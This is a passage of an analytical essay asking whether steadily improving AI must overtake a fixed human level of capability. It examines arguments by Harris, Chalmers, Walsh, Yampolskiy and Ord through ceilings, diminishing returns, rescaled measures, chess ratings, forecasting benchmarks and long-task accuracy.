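# Must Machine Capability Overtake a Fixed Human Intelligence? Diminishing Returns, Ceilings and Human Enhancement

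## The argument from rising machines and unchanging humans

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of engineering that builds computer systems for tasks that take intelligence when people do them, such as playing chess, proving a theorem or forecasting an election. Since the first electronic computers, people have asked whether such systems will one day do these tasks better than humans. One common argument that they will can be drawn as a graph of intelligence over time. The line for machines rises because engineers keep improving them, while the line for humans is flat because the brain hardly changes from one century to the next. According to the argument, the rising line must eventually cross the flat one.

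The expectation that machines will overtake humans dates from the early years of computing. Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, gave a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), in which he forecast that once machines had begun to think, they would soon outstrip human powers. He had almost no record of progress on which to base this forecast.

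Half a century later the physicist Stephen Hawking could point to such a record, and he contrasted it with human biology. The Independent, in *Hawking*, reported an interview with the German magazine *Focus* in which he said: "In contrast with our intellect, computers double their performance every 18 months." He hoped that genetic engineering might keep people ahead. In 2014 he repeated the contrast to the Financial Times, in *Hawking warns on rise of the machines*, and added that humans, "limited by slow biological evolution, couldn't compete, and would be superseded". Doubling every 18 months multiplies a quantity by about a hundred in ten years, but the quantities that double here are speed and memory. Hawking spoke of a risk that computers would go on to develop intelligence, which is a further step.

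Turing and Hawking both expected machines to gain on us fast, but the purest form of the argument doesn't assume speed. The American neuroscientist and philosopher Sam Harris gave this version in *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, a talk at the TEDSummit conference in June 2016. "The rate of progress doesn't matter, because any progress is enough," he said. He added that we don't need exponential growth or Moore's law (the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years): "We just need to keep going." *Can We Avoid a Digital Apocalypse?* (Harris, 2015) had stated much the same condition for superhuman machines: "We need only continue to produce better computers".

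### Capability, training, compute and benchmarks

Intelligence is hard to plot on a graph. It is easier to ask about machine capability, meaning how well the best available AI systems do a stated kind of task or range of tasks. Capability concerns only results, so a system that produces correct proofs has mathematical capability whether or not it understands them or is conscious. The philosopher David Chalmers makes the same stipulation in *The Singularity* (2010). He measures intelligence wholly by behaviour because, he argues, machines with superhuman outputs would transform the world whatever went on inside them.

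Capability is always relative to a task, and machines are much better at some tasks than at others. In his essay for the website Edge, Harris writes that the computer he is typing on already has superhuman memory and calculation. He concludes that "human level" is a false goal, since any general machine would start out far above us in such respects. This is a fair objection to picturing machine capability as a single rising line, and it means that anyone who claims machines will surpass us has to specify the tasks.

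Most current AI systems are models, which are very large sets of numbers that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Training sets those numbers. A computer runs the model on many examples and adjusts the numbers slightly each time to bring the outputs closer to the ones the developers want. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. With more compute, developers can train a larger model on more examples or let a finished model work longer on a problem.

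Researchers measure a model's capability with a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes one such benchmark, FrontierMath, as 300 mathematics questions that range from advanced undergraduate level to problems that challenge even winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. A model's score is the share of questions it gets right. When people say machines are "rising", they have usually seen a series of such scores, each for a newer model.

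### The premises

With these terms the argument is short:

1. Machine capability rises, and goes on rising.
2. Human capability is constant.
3. Therefore machine capability will at some time exceed human capability.

The argument compares machine capability at time t, M(t), with the human level, H, and assumes that machines start below that level, so M(0) < H. Its premises are that M(t) always increases and that H stays constant. It concludes that M(t) > H at some time t. This does not follow from these premises, because M(t) can increase forever and still stay below H.

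Harris rests his case on three assumptions rather than on the bare argument, and he challenges anyone who doubts that superintelligent AI is possible, or even inevitable, to find fault with one of them. The first is that intelligence is a matter of information processing in physical systems; brains are made of atoms, so some arrangement of atoms can think. The second is that people will continue to improve their machines. The third, which he calls the crucial insight, is that humans do not stand on a peak of intelligence, "or anywhere near it, likely". He illustrates this with a scale that runs from a chicken through ordinary people to John von Neumann, a mathematician whom many of his colleagues thought the cleverest man they had met, and that very probably extends far beyond him.

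The assumption about the peak supplies part of what the bare argument lacks, since no machine could pass humans if they already had the highest possible intelligence. Let P be the highest capability that any physical system could have, and let C be the level that actual machines approach as people go on improving them. Harris assumes that P is well above H, but the conclusion requires that C be above H. C cannot be higher than P but may be much lower, so far greater minds could be possible and the machines we build could still level off below H.

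Chalmers separates these possibilities when he lists ways to resist his own argument. Humans might be as intelligent as any system could be. We might be only at a local maximum, with more intelligent systems possible but no easy path to them from systems like us. Or intelligence might have no such limit, but our capacity to create it might stop at about the human level. Chalmers finds none of these very plausible, and he may well be right. But Harris's assumption about the peak contradicts only the first.

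Harris says that we will continue to improve our technology "if we are at all able to". If "keep going" therefore means that nothing will stop us before we reach the highest possible intelligence, then machines do surpass us and the argument is valid. But this is a large claim about what engineering can achieve, and the reasons Harris gives for it concern motive. He says that intelligence is our most valuable resource, and that we want to cure Alzheimer's disease and understand economies. Those are good reasons to expect that people will keep trying, but they have little bearing on how much each further attempt will yield. The talk's claim that any progress is enough needs correcting, because progress is enough only if it adds up to the remaining gap between machines and humans.

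### Whose performance is the line?

The premise about humans also needs defining, because "human capability" might mean the performance of an average person, the best individual or an organised group, and machines pass these at different times. Comparisons should therefore use a "human line", meaning a level of human performance, and specify whose performance it is and what tools those people had. Overtaking then means that machine capability rises above that line by any margin.

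Forecasting shows how far apart the lines can be. ForecastBench is a benchmark on which people and AI models give probabilities for future events, such as whether a swimmer will still hold a world record next month. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaged over all questions. Perfect foresight scores 0, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The human participants include a group from the general public and a group of "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of prediction.

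In October 2025 Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that models had overtaken the public at forecasting. Over the previous year, the public's median forecast had fallen from second place, behind only the superforecasters, to 22nd. The superforecasters still led, with an adjusted score of 0.081 against 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, although on questions taken from prediction markets GPT-4.5 largely copied the market forecast that the test supplied. Bastani and colleagues extended the trend in a straight line and estimated that models would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

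Parity seems to have come slightly before that central date. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could no longer statistically distinguish several systems from the superforecasters, and that the figures fit a tie better than a lead. AI systems therefore took at least most of a year to go from passing the public to matching the superforecasters on the same test.

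The superforecasters' score on ForecastBench is the score of their median forecast, so it measures the group rather than its best member. Commenting on the copy of the 2025 post that the Forecasting Research Institute put on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader objected that a crowd's median is typically more accurate than any particular member, so a fair comparison would set one model against one superforecaster, or a crowd against a crowd. If that holds here, models probably passed the best single forecaster some time before they caught up with the group, but the published rankings do not show when.

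The same case raises a doubt about the word "constant". The superforecasters last made predictions for the benchmark in 2024, and the human baseline since then has been a statistical extrapolation from that one round. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment complained that the institute was comparing steadily improving systems with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment organises superforecasters, so it has a stake, but the complaint is sound as far as it goes, and the institute concedes that the extrapolation grows less reliable with time. Human performance stayed flat in this comparison because nobody had measured it again. A new round with the superforecasters is due in autumn 2026.

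Tools and group size matter just as much. For a 2025 competition, Epoch AI gathered about forty strong mathematics students and subject experts in eight teams and gave them 23 FrontierMath questions. They had four and a half hours and internet access but no AI tools. The average team solved 19% of the questions, and about 35% were solved by at least one team. OpenAI's o4-mini, a small model of that year, solved 22%, more than the average team but less than the eight teams combined. Neither human figure is the right baseline, because most teams lacked experts in some fields, which lowers the average, and the combined figure gives the humans eight attempts at each question and the model one. Epoch AI estimated the human baseline for the full benchmark at 30 to 50%, but called the idea of a human baseline ambiguous.

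Even when machines are compared with a single person, the date they overtake him depends on what counts as passing him. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020) dates the first complete chess program to about 1957 and puts it at the level of a human beginner, though the sources for that are poor. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997. But winning a match does not prove greater strength overall, and the best program's rating passed the best human rating only in 2006, when Rybka 1.2 stood at 2902 and Kasparov at 2851. Programs had passed the average player, rated about 1500, much earlier.

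Chalmers holds the human standard fixed by definition. He defines "AI" as a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" as one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. (He has no term for a machine that outdoes an organised group.) He then stipulates that the baseline is current human standards, and that people whose thinking relies on non-biological parts, such as brain implants, count as artificial. This makes the premise about humans true by definition, since a standard set at today's level cannot move. But a person with a sufficiently powerful implant would then be AI+, so if people improved themselves in this way and no separate machine ever outdid them, AI would still count as having surpassed humanity. Whether AI, so defined, will surpass today's humans and whether machines will surpass the people alive at the time, including any implants they have, are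 both legitimate questions, but answering one does not settle the other. Someone who worries about being left behind by machines is asking the second.

### Can, will and must

People in this debate tend to conflate three claims: that machines can overtake a given level of human intelligence, that they will do so by some date, and that they must do so.

The physical assumption provides most of the support for the claim that machines can overtake us. Chalmers offers two arguments that they can at least equal us. The first is that the brain is a machine, so a close enough simulation of it would behave as it does. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too, and faster. He then argues that machines can exceed us because most ways of building such a system would be open to further improvement, as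 nearly all programs are. One can dispute each step, but the burden of proof lies with whoever holds that the human level is special.

Claims that give a date are forecasts based on trends and judgment, and their record is mixed. Chalmers lists the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 1996 expected runaway machine intelligence by 2021 and later withdrew the estimate. Chalmers himself wrote in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100. A failed forecast is evidence against the method used to make it, but does not show that machines cannot overtake us.

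Harris claims that machines must overtake humans. Davey (2016), in *Sam Harris TED Talk*, a summary for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, says that anyone who accepts the three assumptions will recognise superintelligent AI as inevitable. Harris himself dismisses talk of 50 or 100 years as a "non sequitur". Since his argument does not depend on the rate of progress, a slow decade or even a slow century would not count against it, and fast decades would not support it. Rapid progress is evidence that overtaking is near, but it cannot make an invalid inference valid. The word "inevitable" also conflicts with the hedge in the assumption about the peak. If it is only likely that we are far from the peak, the conclusion is at best likely too.

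Whether machines must overtake humans also depends on what might stop the work. Harris can think only of catastrophes such as nuclear war, a pandemic or an asteroid impact. Chalmers qualifies every step of his argument with "absent defeaters", and his defeaters include disinclination and active prevention as well as disasters. For example, people might decide that such machines were a bad idea and forbid the research. His conclusion is easier to defend because it is conditional.

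### Overtaking without an explosion

Harris moves in one sentence from machines that are smarter than we are to machines that improve themselves, and from there to an intelligence explosion, meaning rapid growth in which AI systems design ever better AI systems. Good, who coined the phrase, reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than us at all such activities could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence "would be left far behind". Overtaking humans is a much smaller event, because machines only have to pass a stated human level once, and their progress afterwards may be fast, slow or nil.

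The argument for an intelligence explosion also assumes what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that gains in intelligence always bring proportionate gains in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Machines could overtake humans even if this thesis were false. Chalmers considers it the argument's most crucial assumption and the most promising one for an opponent to attack.

The computer scientist Toby Walsh attacks this argument but still expects machines to surpass us. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), he argues that being good at a task differs from being good at improving one's ability to do it. Deep learning, the method behind most current AI, had by then made computers much better at recognising speech, but this had done nothing to improve deep learning itself; every advance in the method had come from people. The example describes the systems of ten years ago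 and would need checking against today's, but the distinction does not depend on it. Walsh also asks which human level a machine must exceed before the runaway begins, the average or that of the smartest person who ever lived, and finds no reason why either should be a tipping point. He says explicitly that he is not predicting that AI will fall short of superhuman intelligence. Like many of his colleagues, he thought it was 30 or 40 years away, or about 2046 to 2056, though he said we might have to program much of it "painfully ourselves".

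Walsh's position is consistent, so a good objection to the explosion may not count against overtaking. An explosion also need not wait for machines to overtake us. Chalmers observes that a system well below human level in general, but good at designing its successors, could in principle start the process of self-improvement, which would then pass every level of human ability.

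## Why steady improvement need not cross a fixed line

Suppose that machines are at 60 on some scale of capability and the human line is fixed at 100. Machines gain 15 points in the first year, and in each later year they gain half as much as in the year before. After one, two and three years they are at 75, 82.5 and 86.25. Harris's argument requires only that engineers keep improving their machines. These machines improve every year, but they never reach 90, so they stay below the human line.

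By a standard theorem, a quantity that always rises either eventually passes every number or has a ceiling, which is the lowest value it never exceeds. If it has a ceiling, it gets as close to that ceiling as one likes. With a ceiling of 90, for example, the quantity cannot always stay at least a point below 90, because its ceiling would then be 89 or less. Mathematicians say that the quantity converges to its ceiling, which they call an asymptote. The theorem does not specify where the ceiling lies.

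Machines therefore overtake humans if and only if their capability has no ceiling or has one above the human line. A ceiling exactly at the line isn't high enough, because a quantity that keeps rising never reaches its ceiling.

### Four ways to rise from 60

The table compares the curve that levels off at 90 with three others that start at the same point. On one, the gap to 110 halves every year. The other two are logarithmic. Log₂ counts doublings (log₂ 8 is 3, because doubling 1 three times gives 8), so machines on these curves gain a fixed number of points each time 1 + t doubles, where t is the time in years. The fast curve gains ten points per doubling and the slow curve gains one.

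| Curve | Capability after t years | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 15 | Ceiling | Reaches 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels off at 90 | 90 − 30/2^t | 75 | 82.5 | 86.25 | just under 90 | 90 | never |
| Levels off at 110 | 110 − 50/2^t | 85 | 97.5 | 103.75 | just under 110 | 110 | after 2.3 years |
| Fast logarithm | 60 + 10 log₂(1 + t) | 70 | 75.8 | 80 | 100 | none | after 15 years |
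| Slow logarithm | 60 + log₂(1 + t) | 61 | 61.6 | 62 | 64 | none | after about 1.1 trillion years |

All four curves show diminishing returns: each further unit of time, money or effort brings a smaller gain than the one before. Yet three of them pass the human line, and two have no ceiling. So evidence that progress in AI is getting harder is not by itself evidence that it will stop. A ceiling prevents overtaking only if it lies at or below the human line. The curve that levels off at 110, for example, passes 100 before any of the others.

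The early years are a poor guide to which curve capability is following. For almost seven years, the curve that levels off at 90 stays above the fast logarithm, which later passes it and crosses the line. In *A History of First Step Fallacies*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (2012) criticised AI researchers for treating early success as a promise of eventual success, and this example supports at least the logic of his criticism.

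The slow logarithm will eventually cross the line, but it takes about eighty times the present age of the universe, so the crossing has no practical importance. It differs from the fast logarithm only in gaining a tenth as many points per doubling. At five points per doubling the crossing takes 255 years, and at two points about a million. The height of the line also has a large effect. Raising it from 100 to 110 delays the fast logarithm's crossing from year 15 to year 31, and raising it to 120 delays the crossing to year 63. The date of overtaking on a curve like this therefore depends heavily on whether we compare machines with an average person or with the best one.

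Exponential growth can cross a fixed line later than logarithmic growth. A post on the blog of CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, gives the example of a savings account at 1% interest, which grows exponentially without making its owner rich. Machines that started at 60 and improved by 1% a year would pass 100 after 51 years, more than three decades later than under the fast logarithm.

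### When shrinking gains stop and when they do not

What separates the curves with a ceiling from those without one is the speed of progress at each level of capability. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes this speed as a function of the level that machines have already reached. If the speed is above zero at every level, however small it becomes, capability eventually passes every level. If it falls to zero somewhere, capability levels off there. On the curve that levels off at 90, the speed is proportional to the distance left to 90, so it vanishes at 90. On the fast logarithm the speed halves with every ten points gained, but half of a positive speed is still positive. (The rule assumes that speed depends smoothly on the level reached and on nothing else. If funding dried up, say, progress could stop at any level.)

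Returns can diminish steeply without producing a ceiling. In one case Ord tabulates, the speed of progress is proportional to capability raised to the power −999. Doubling capability divides the speed by a number with about 300 digits, yet capability still grows without limit, roughly as the thousandth root of time. Economists' standard models of research describe diminishing returns with a power law of this kind, so in those models diminishing returns alone can never stop capability from growing. Ord warns that this result comes from the simplicity of the formula, and that slightly more flexible equations easily produce a ceiling. A forecaster who fits a power law to past progress therefore assumes there is no ceiling.

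The same approach gives the date of a crossing. The time needed for a small gain is the size of the gain divided by the speed of improvement at that level, and adding up these times from 60 to 100 gives the time until the crossing. Speeds above 100 don't enter the sum. Overtaking therefore depends only on the speed of improvement between the machines' current level and the human line, whereas an intelligence explosion depends on what happens far above that line.

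A plateau is a long stretch with little or no progress, and it may or may not be final. From the twelfth year on, machines on the curve that levels off at 90 gain less than a hundredth of a point a year, which any observer would call a plateau. Suppose somebody then invents a new method of building machines, with a ceiling of 110. Progress resumes and machines pass the line. Anyone who had taken 90 as the ceiling for all machines would have been wrong, because it was the ceiling for only one method.

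Growth can also be very fast before it flattens. An S-curve starts out nearly exponential and levels off at a ceiling. The standard example is the logistic curve, which Ord obtains by subtracting a braking term, tiny at first, from exponential growth. If the ceiling is 90, the percentage growth rate is still nine tenths of its initial value at level 9, then falls to half at 45 and a tenth at 81. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, note that friction usually bends runaway growth into an S-curve in finite natural systems, and that nobody knows where the bend will come for AI research done by AI. They also leave open whether AI will soon plateau near human level.

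The result also depends on what the horizontal axis measures. Returns can diminish per unit of compute but stay constant per year if compute grows fast enough. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute (compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms) has been growing about tenfold a year. They multiply yearly gains of 1.5 times from cheaper hardware, 2.5 times from investment and 3 times from better algorithms, and round down. If the slow logarithm describes compute instead of years, each doubling of effective compute adds one point. Machines need forty doublings to get from 60 to 100, and tenfold growth supplies about 3.3 a year, so the crossing takes about twelve years instead of a trillion.

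Those twelve years would require a trillionfold increase in effective compute, which may well be unaffordable. But the calculation shows why a claim of "diminishing returns" is incomplete unless it specifies which input the returns are to. Genewein and colleagues say that progress would be slow if linear growth in capability took exponentially more compute, but linear growth that continues would still eventually pass any fixed level.

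### Shrinking gains in the dispute over an explosion

Writers on the intelligence explosion have argued about shrinking gains for years. Walsh points out that a system might improve itself infinitely many times while its total improvement stays bounded. If each generation's gain is half the previous one, he says, the system never more than doubles its intelligence.

A first gain of g followed by g/2, g/4 and so on adds up to 2g, so the limit is the starting level plus twice the first gain. That equals double the starting level only if the first gain is half that level. Machines at 60 would then gain 30 points, then 15, then 7.5, passing 100 at the second step and approaching a limit of 120. Both curves in the table that level off are also halving series, with first gains of 15 and 25. In general, a halving series crosses the line only if its first gain is more than half the gap, which here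 means more than 20 points. Walsh's series is a good reason to doubt that endless self-improvement must explode, but it does not rule out overtaking, and Walsh himself expects superhuman machines.

In *The Singularity May Be Near*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2017) answered Walsh with the harmonic series, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on. Its terms shrink towards zero, but its sum grows without limit because 1/3 and 1/4 together exceed 1/2, as do the next four terms, the next eight, and so on forever. If machines at 60 gain 10 points in the first generation and 5 in the second, their gains so far fit both a halving series and the harmonic series. If the gains keep halving, the total approaches 80. If they follow the harmonic series, the third gain is 3.3 instead of 2.5, and machines pass 100 at the 31st generation.

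Yampolskiy adds that a system's improvements might also make its later discoveries more valuable, and concludes that it is "just as possible" that returns will not diminish. But two outcomes can both be possible without being equally likely. In earlier work that he quotes in the same paper, he instead expected an initial burst of easy improvements followed by ever fewer and smaller ones, "producing a Bell curve of valuable changes". Gains that follow a bell curve add up to an S-curve, which has a ceiling. The harmonic series is a counterexample to the claim that shrinking gains must level off, but we would have to measure whether the gains in AI shrink that slowly.

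Chalmers suggests that gains might shrink in percentage terms, with a 10% increase in intelligence yielding only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. These gains compound, but the product 1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 × ... approaches only about 1.21, so even infinitely many improvements leave the system about 21% above where it began. Chalmers suggests that superintelligence might mean 100 times human intelligence. Steady gains of 10% would reach that level in 49 generations, whereas the shrinking gains never come close.

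Whether this series leads to overtaking depends on where it starts. Machines that start at 60 would stop just short of 73, while those that start at 83 or above would pass 100. In Chalmers's argument the series starts from a machine that is already more intelligent than any human, so overtaking has happened before the first gain, and the shrinking gains prevent only the explosion. He calls diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an explosion, though he doubts that returns would diminish in this way. He argues that small differences in design ability seem to make large differences to what gets designed. His example is that Turing designed a computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance.

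The philosopher David Thorstad objects to that reply. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Chalmers's evidence is local. It supports the view that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in design ability at some points in time, but an explosion requires this to hold at every point. The objection is fair against the explosion but has much less force against overtaking, which needs progress only along a limited stretch. Local evidence is enough if it covers that stretch.

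### The repaired argument

The original argument needs a premise about where progress leads as well as one about its direction. In its repaired form it runs:

1. People go on improving machines, and machine capability comes as close as one likes to the reachable ceiling (or passes every level, if there is no ceiling).
2. The reachable ceiling lies above the human line.
3. The human line stays where it is.
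4. Therefore machine capability will at some time exceed the human line.

This argument is valid. If the ceiling is 110 and machines get arbitrarily close to it, they must eventually come within 10 points of it, which puts them above 100.

The argument now depends mostly on the second premise, which would only restate the conclusion if "reachable ceiling" meant the level that machines will in fact approach. A rising quantity passes a line exactly when its ceiling, in that sense, is above the line. The term must therefore mean the highest level to which people could bring machines with the methods they can find and the resources they can commit, which can be investigated separately. The first premise then adds that people will find those methods and commit those resources.

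Ord lists possible ceilings on intelligence, several of which could stop people well short of what physics allows. The highest are the limits of intelligence itself, since even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world and could not predict every chaotic system. Next is the most intelligence that a given amount of resources can produce. A kind of hardware, such as silicon chips, or a kind of algorithm, such as neural networks, may have a lower limit still. Training data may lack information that some skills require. The ascent may also stall before any of these limits because of shortcomings in the AI that starts it. Harris's assumption about the peak concerns only the highest limits on this list.

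Ord also reports that most people who study self-improving AI expect it to level off somewhere. Many who expect an explosion and many who don't therefore agree that there is a ceiling, but disagree about how high it is.

Another way to repair the argument is to assume a minimum gain. If machines gain at least two points every year until they reach the line, they cover 40 points within 20 years, and the argument needs no separate claim about a ceiling. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) uses this approach to prove that AI systems reach superhuman thresholds with finite resources. It assumes that, as long as a system is below the threshold on some measure, each further unit of resources raises its score by at least a fixed positive amount. The result follows immediately from that assumption, but the assumption rules out the curve that levels off at 90, and the two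 sides disagree about whether we are on such a curve.

Chalmers defends his argument for an intelligence explosion in a similar way. The AI researcher Drew McDermott had objected that a series of increases, each exponentially smaller than the last, will reach a limit. In his reply to critics, Chalmers answers that his definitions exclude such a series, because each system must exceed its predecessor by at least a fixed amount. He admits that McDermott can still deny that a sequence of systems meeting this condition will exist.

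A minimum yearly gain guarantees overtaking even if it holds only until capability reaches the human line. The fast logarithm has no permanent minimum above zero, because its yearly gains shrink towards zero. Over its first fifteen years, however, its smallest yearly gain is 0.93 points, and gains of that size alone would close a 40-point gap in 43 years. Assuming a minimum over a limited range is much more modest than assuming one forever, and it also gives a date by which capability must cross the line. The repaired argument gives no such date, and the slow logarithm satisfies all its premises.

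### Chalmers's extension premise

Chalmers's own case for overtaking rests on what he calls the extension premise: if there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades, absent defeaters. By AI he means a machine at least as intelligent as the average human, and by AI+ one more intelligent than any human.

Chalmers argues for the premise in three steps. People will produce AI by an extendible method, which he defines as one that can easily be improved to yield more intelligent systems. They will then be able to extend the method, and extending it will yield AI+. He holds that the last two steps follow immediately from this definition, so the only real question is whether the method will be extendible.

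A method of creating intelligence is extendible if improving it produces more intelligent systems, and not every method is. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but doing it better doesn't produce geniuses. Brain emulation, the detailed simulation of a particular brain, has a similar limitation. Beyond a certain point a better emulation is only a more faithful copy, so the method has a ceiling at the level of the original. Chalmers thinks that direct programming, machine learning and artificial evolution are extendible, since people can usually improve a program or a learning algorithm, or run the process for longer. If the first AI came from emulation, he expects that emulated brains on faster hardware would help us find an extendible method.

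Walsh quotes the sentence about machine learning and asks why improvement should be likely. He writes that progress in learning algorithms has been neither especially fast nor easy. Algorithms frequently "top out" on a task, and then adjusting their settings or the features they use no longer seems to help. A method that tops out below the human line behaves like the curve that levels off at 90. If all the methods that produce AI were like this, the extension premise would fail.

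But Walsh's own account of deep learning weakens the objection. He says its successes came largely from bigger data sets and deeper networks, and he quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who explained that earlier networks had failed at continuous speech because "they were not big enough". The method had stalled, and people extended it by making it bigger. Chalmers's definition requires only that someone can improve the method, and adding data and compute counts as much as finding a cleverer algorithm. Walsh is right that an algorithm with fixed resources often reaches a limit, but to block the extension premise, the limit would have to remain even with more resources and a different algorithm.

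Yampolskiy replies to Walsh that a system superior to humans in every domain would also be superior at AI research, and so could improve its successors up to whatever limit theory or physics imposes. This gives some support to the idea of an intelligence explosion, but it cannot support the extension premise, because it assumes a machine that has already overtaken us. Yampolskiy grants that the possibility of further improvement is speculative, and calls Walsh's objection probably the strongest against an explosion.

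McDermott had also complained that no method is extendible without limit. Chalmers replies that "small finite extendibility is enough" for the step from AI to AI+. This is the right kind of answer, because passing a fixed line takes only a finite gain, but it is less clear how small that gain can be. A method that is easy to improve might still reach its limit somewhere between the average person and the most intelligent one. Machines did cover that distance in chess, and a similar one in forecasting, which supports Chalmers, though the definition of an extendible method did not guarantee that they would.

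## How the choice of measure creates or hides diminishing returns

The curves in the previous section run from 60 towards a human line at 100, but capability has no natural unit to fix the size of a point. Rescaling means replacing a measure with another that ranks all systems in the same order but spaces them differently. This can make the same history look like stagnation or acceleration.

Under the fast logarithm, machines gain ten points each time 1 + t doubles. The table shows this history on four scales. The doubling scale starts at 1 and doubles with every ten points. The squared scale squares those values, and the fraction scale converts each value x on the doubling scale to x/(1 + x).

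| Scale | Start | Year 1 | Year 3 | Year 7 | Year 15 | Human line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| Doubling scale | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| Squared scale | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 256 |
| Fraction scale | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

Yearly gains shrink when measured in points, stay constant on the doubling scale and grow on the squared scale. On the fraction scale, they shrink so fast that capability never reaches 1. Yet machines match humans in year 15 on every scale and surpass them afterwards, because changing the scale converts human and machine scores by the same rule.

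The fraction scale puts a ceiling on growth that had none, because x/(1 + x) stays below 1 however large x becomes. But a machine above the human line stays above it. If the human line is at 16 on the doubling scale and a machine is at 17, they become 0.941 and 0.944 on the fraction scale. The choice of measure can therefore affect whether growth has a ceiling, but not whether machines rise above the human line.

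Rescaling also cannot make machines overtake humans if their capability levels off below the human level. On the curve that levels off at 90, the gap to 90 halves every year. If we measured capability by the number of halvings, it would grow by one a year forever, but humans, who are already above 90, would have no score on this scale. Any scale that does give humans a score must place them above every level these machines reach, so the machines' growth on that scale is bounded.

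Walsh remarks that whether intelligence grows exponentially "depends entirely on the scale", since exponential growth is linear on a logarithmic scale. Chalmers concedes that if his argument for an intelligence explosion succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. He therefore admits only measures that fit our intuitive judgments of intelligence well enough.

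The claim that there will be an intelligence explosion needs this restriction on the scale because it is about speed and distance. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad describes such a hypothesis as the claim that a specified quantity will grow at an accelerating rate and that this will cause a break in human history. Changing the scale can create or remove the acceleration. The restriction isn't needed for the claim that machines will overtake humans by some margin, however small, because that claim is only about order.

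The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, found no evidence that intelligence was increasing exponentially, however one measured it. This can't be literally true, because any steadily rising measure can be rescaled to double every year. His complaint makes more sense as a demand for a measure that somebody has an independent reason to use. When he asked the inventor Ray Kurzweil for evidence, Kurzweil replied that AI improves level by level, and that each further level takes exponentially more computation and complexity. Kelly considers this almost the opposite of an explosion, and he is right if progress is measured in levels. But Kurzweil added that not many levels remained before machines were comparable to the human neocortex, which he expected by 2029. If he was right about the number of levels, steady progress would be enough for machines to reach that point.

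A claim of diminishing returns therefore has to specify the scale of the output as well as the input. Scales deserve more attention when their units mean something to the people who use them. Two such units are the chance of winning a game and the length of a job, and the same progress can look different when measured in each.

### Chess ratings and long tasks

In chess, the Elo system uses the difference between two players' ratings to calculate their expected scores, counting a draw as half a win. A player who leads by d points has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) per game. Leads of 200, 400 and 800 points give expected scores of about 76%, 91% and 99%. Starting from equal ratings, the first 200 points add 26 percentage points to the expected score, the next 200 add 15, and the 400 after that add only 8.

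Suppose a program starts 800 points behind an unchanging champion and gains 100 points a year. Its expected score is 1% at first, 9% after four years, 50% after eight, 91% after twelve and 99% after sixteen. The rating rises in a straight line while the score follows an S-curve with a ceiling at 100%. One could also count how many points the program wins for each point it loses. That ratio is 10 to 1 at a lead of 400 and 100 to 1 at a lead of 800, so it grows exponentially. (The expected score is this ratio put through x/(1 + x): ten elevenths is 91%.)

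Parity comes in year eight on all three measures, and on each of them even a small lead counts as overtaking. Rybka's 51-point rating lead over Kasparov in 2006, taken at face value, gave it an expected score of only about 57%, but that is enough for a program to have overtaken him.

Long tasks show the reverse pattern, in which small gains on one scale are large on another. Consider a job of n steps that a single mistake ruins. If a system gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, it completes the job with probability p^n. It has an even chance of success when n = ln(0.5)/ln(p), which at high accuracy is close to 0.69 divided by the error rate. That is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, 693 at 99.9%, and 6,931 at 99.99%. The improvement from 99.9% to 99.99% is a tenth as large in percentage points as the improvement from 99% to 99.9%, but it adds about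 ten times as many steps.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that tests made of short questions can give a false impression of slowing progress. For the feasible length to double at regular intervals, starting from a single step, accuracy per step must rise from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92% and then 96%. The gains in accuracy shrink from 21 points to 4 while the length grows exponentially. The research organisation METR had already found that the length of software tasks that models complete half the time was doubling about every seven months.

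If accuracy per step levels off at 99.9%, though, the feasible length levels off at 693 steps. The length can grow without limit only if the error rate can get arbitrarily close to zero, and we can't determine from the formula whether it can.

### An experiment on adding up

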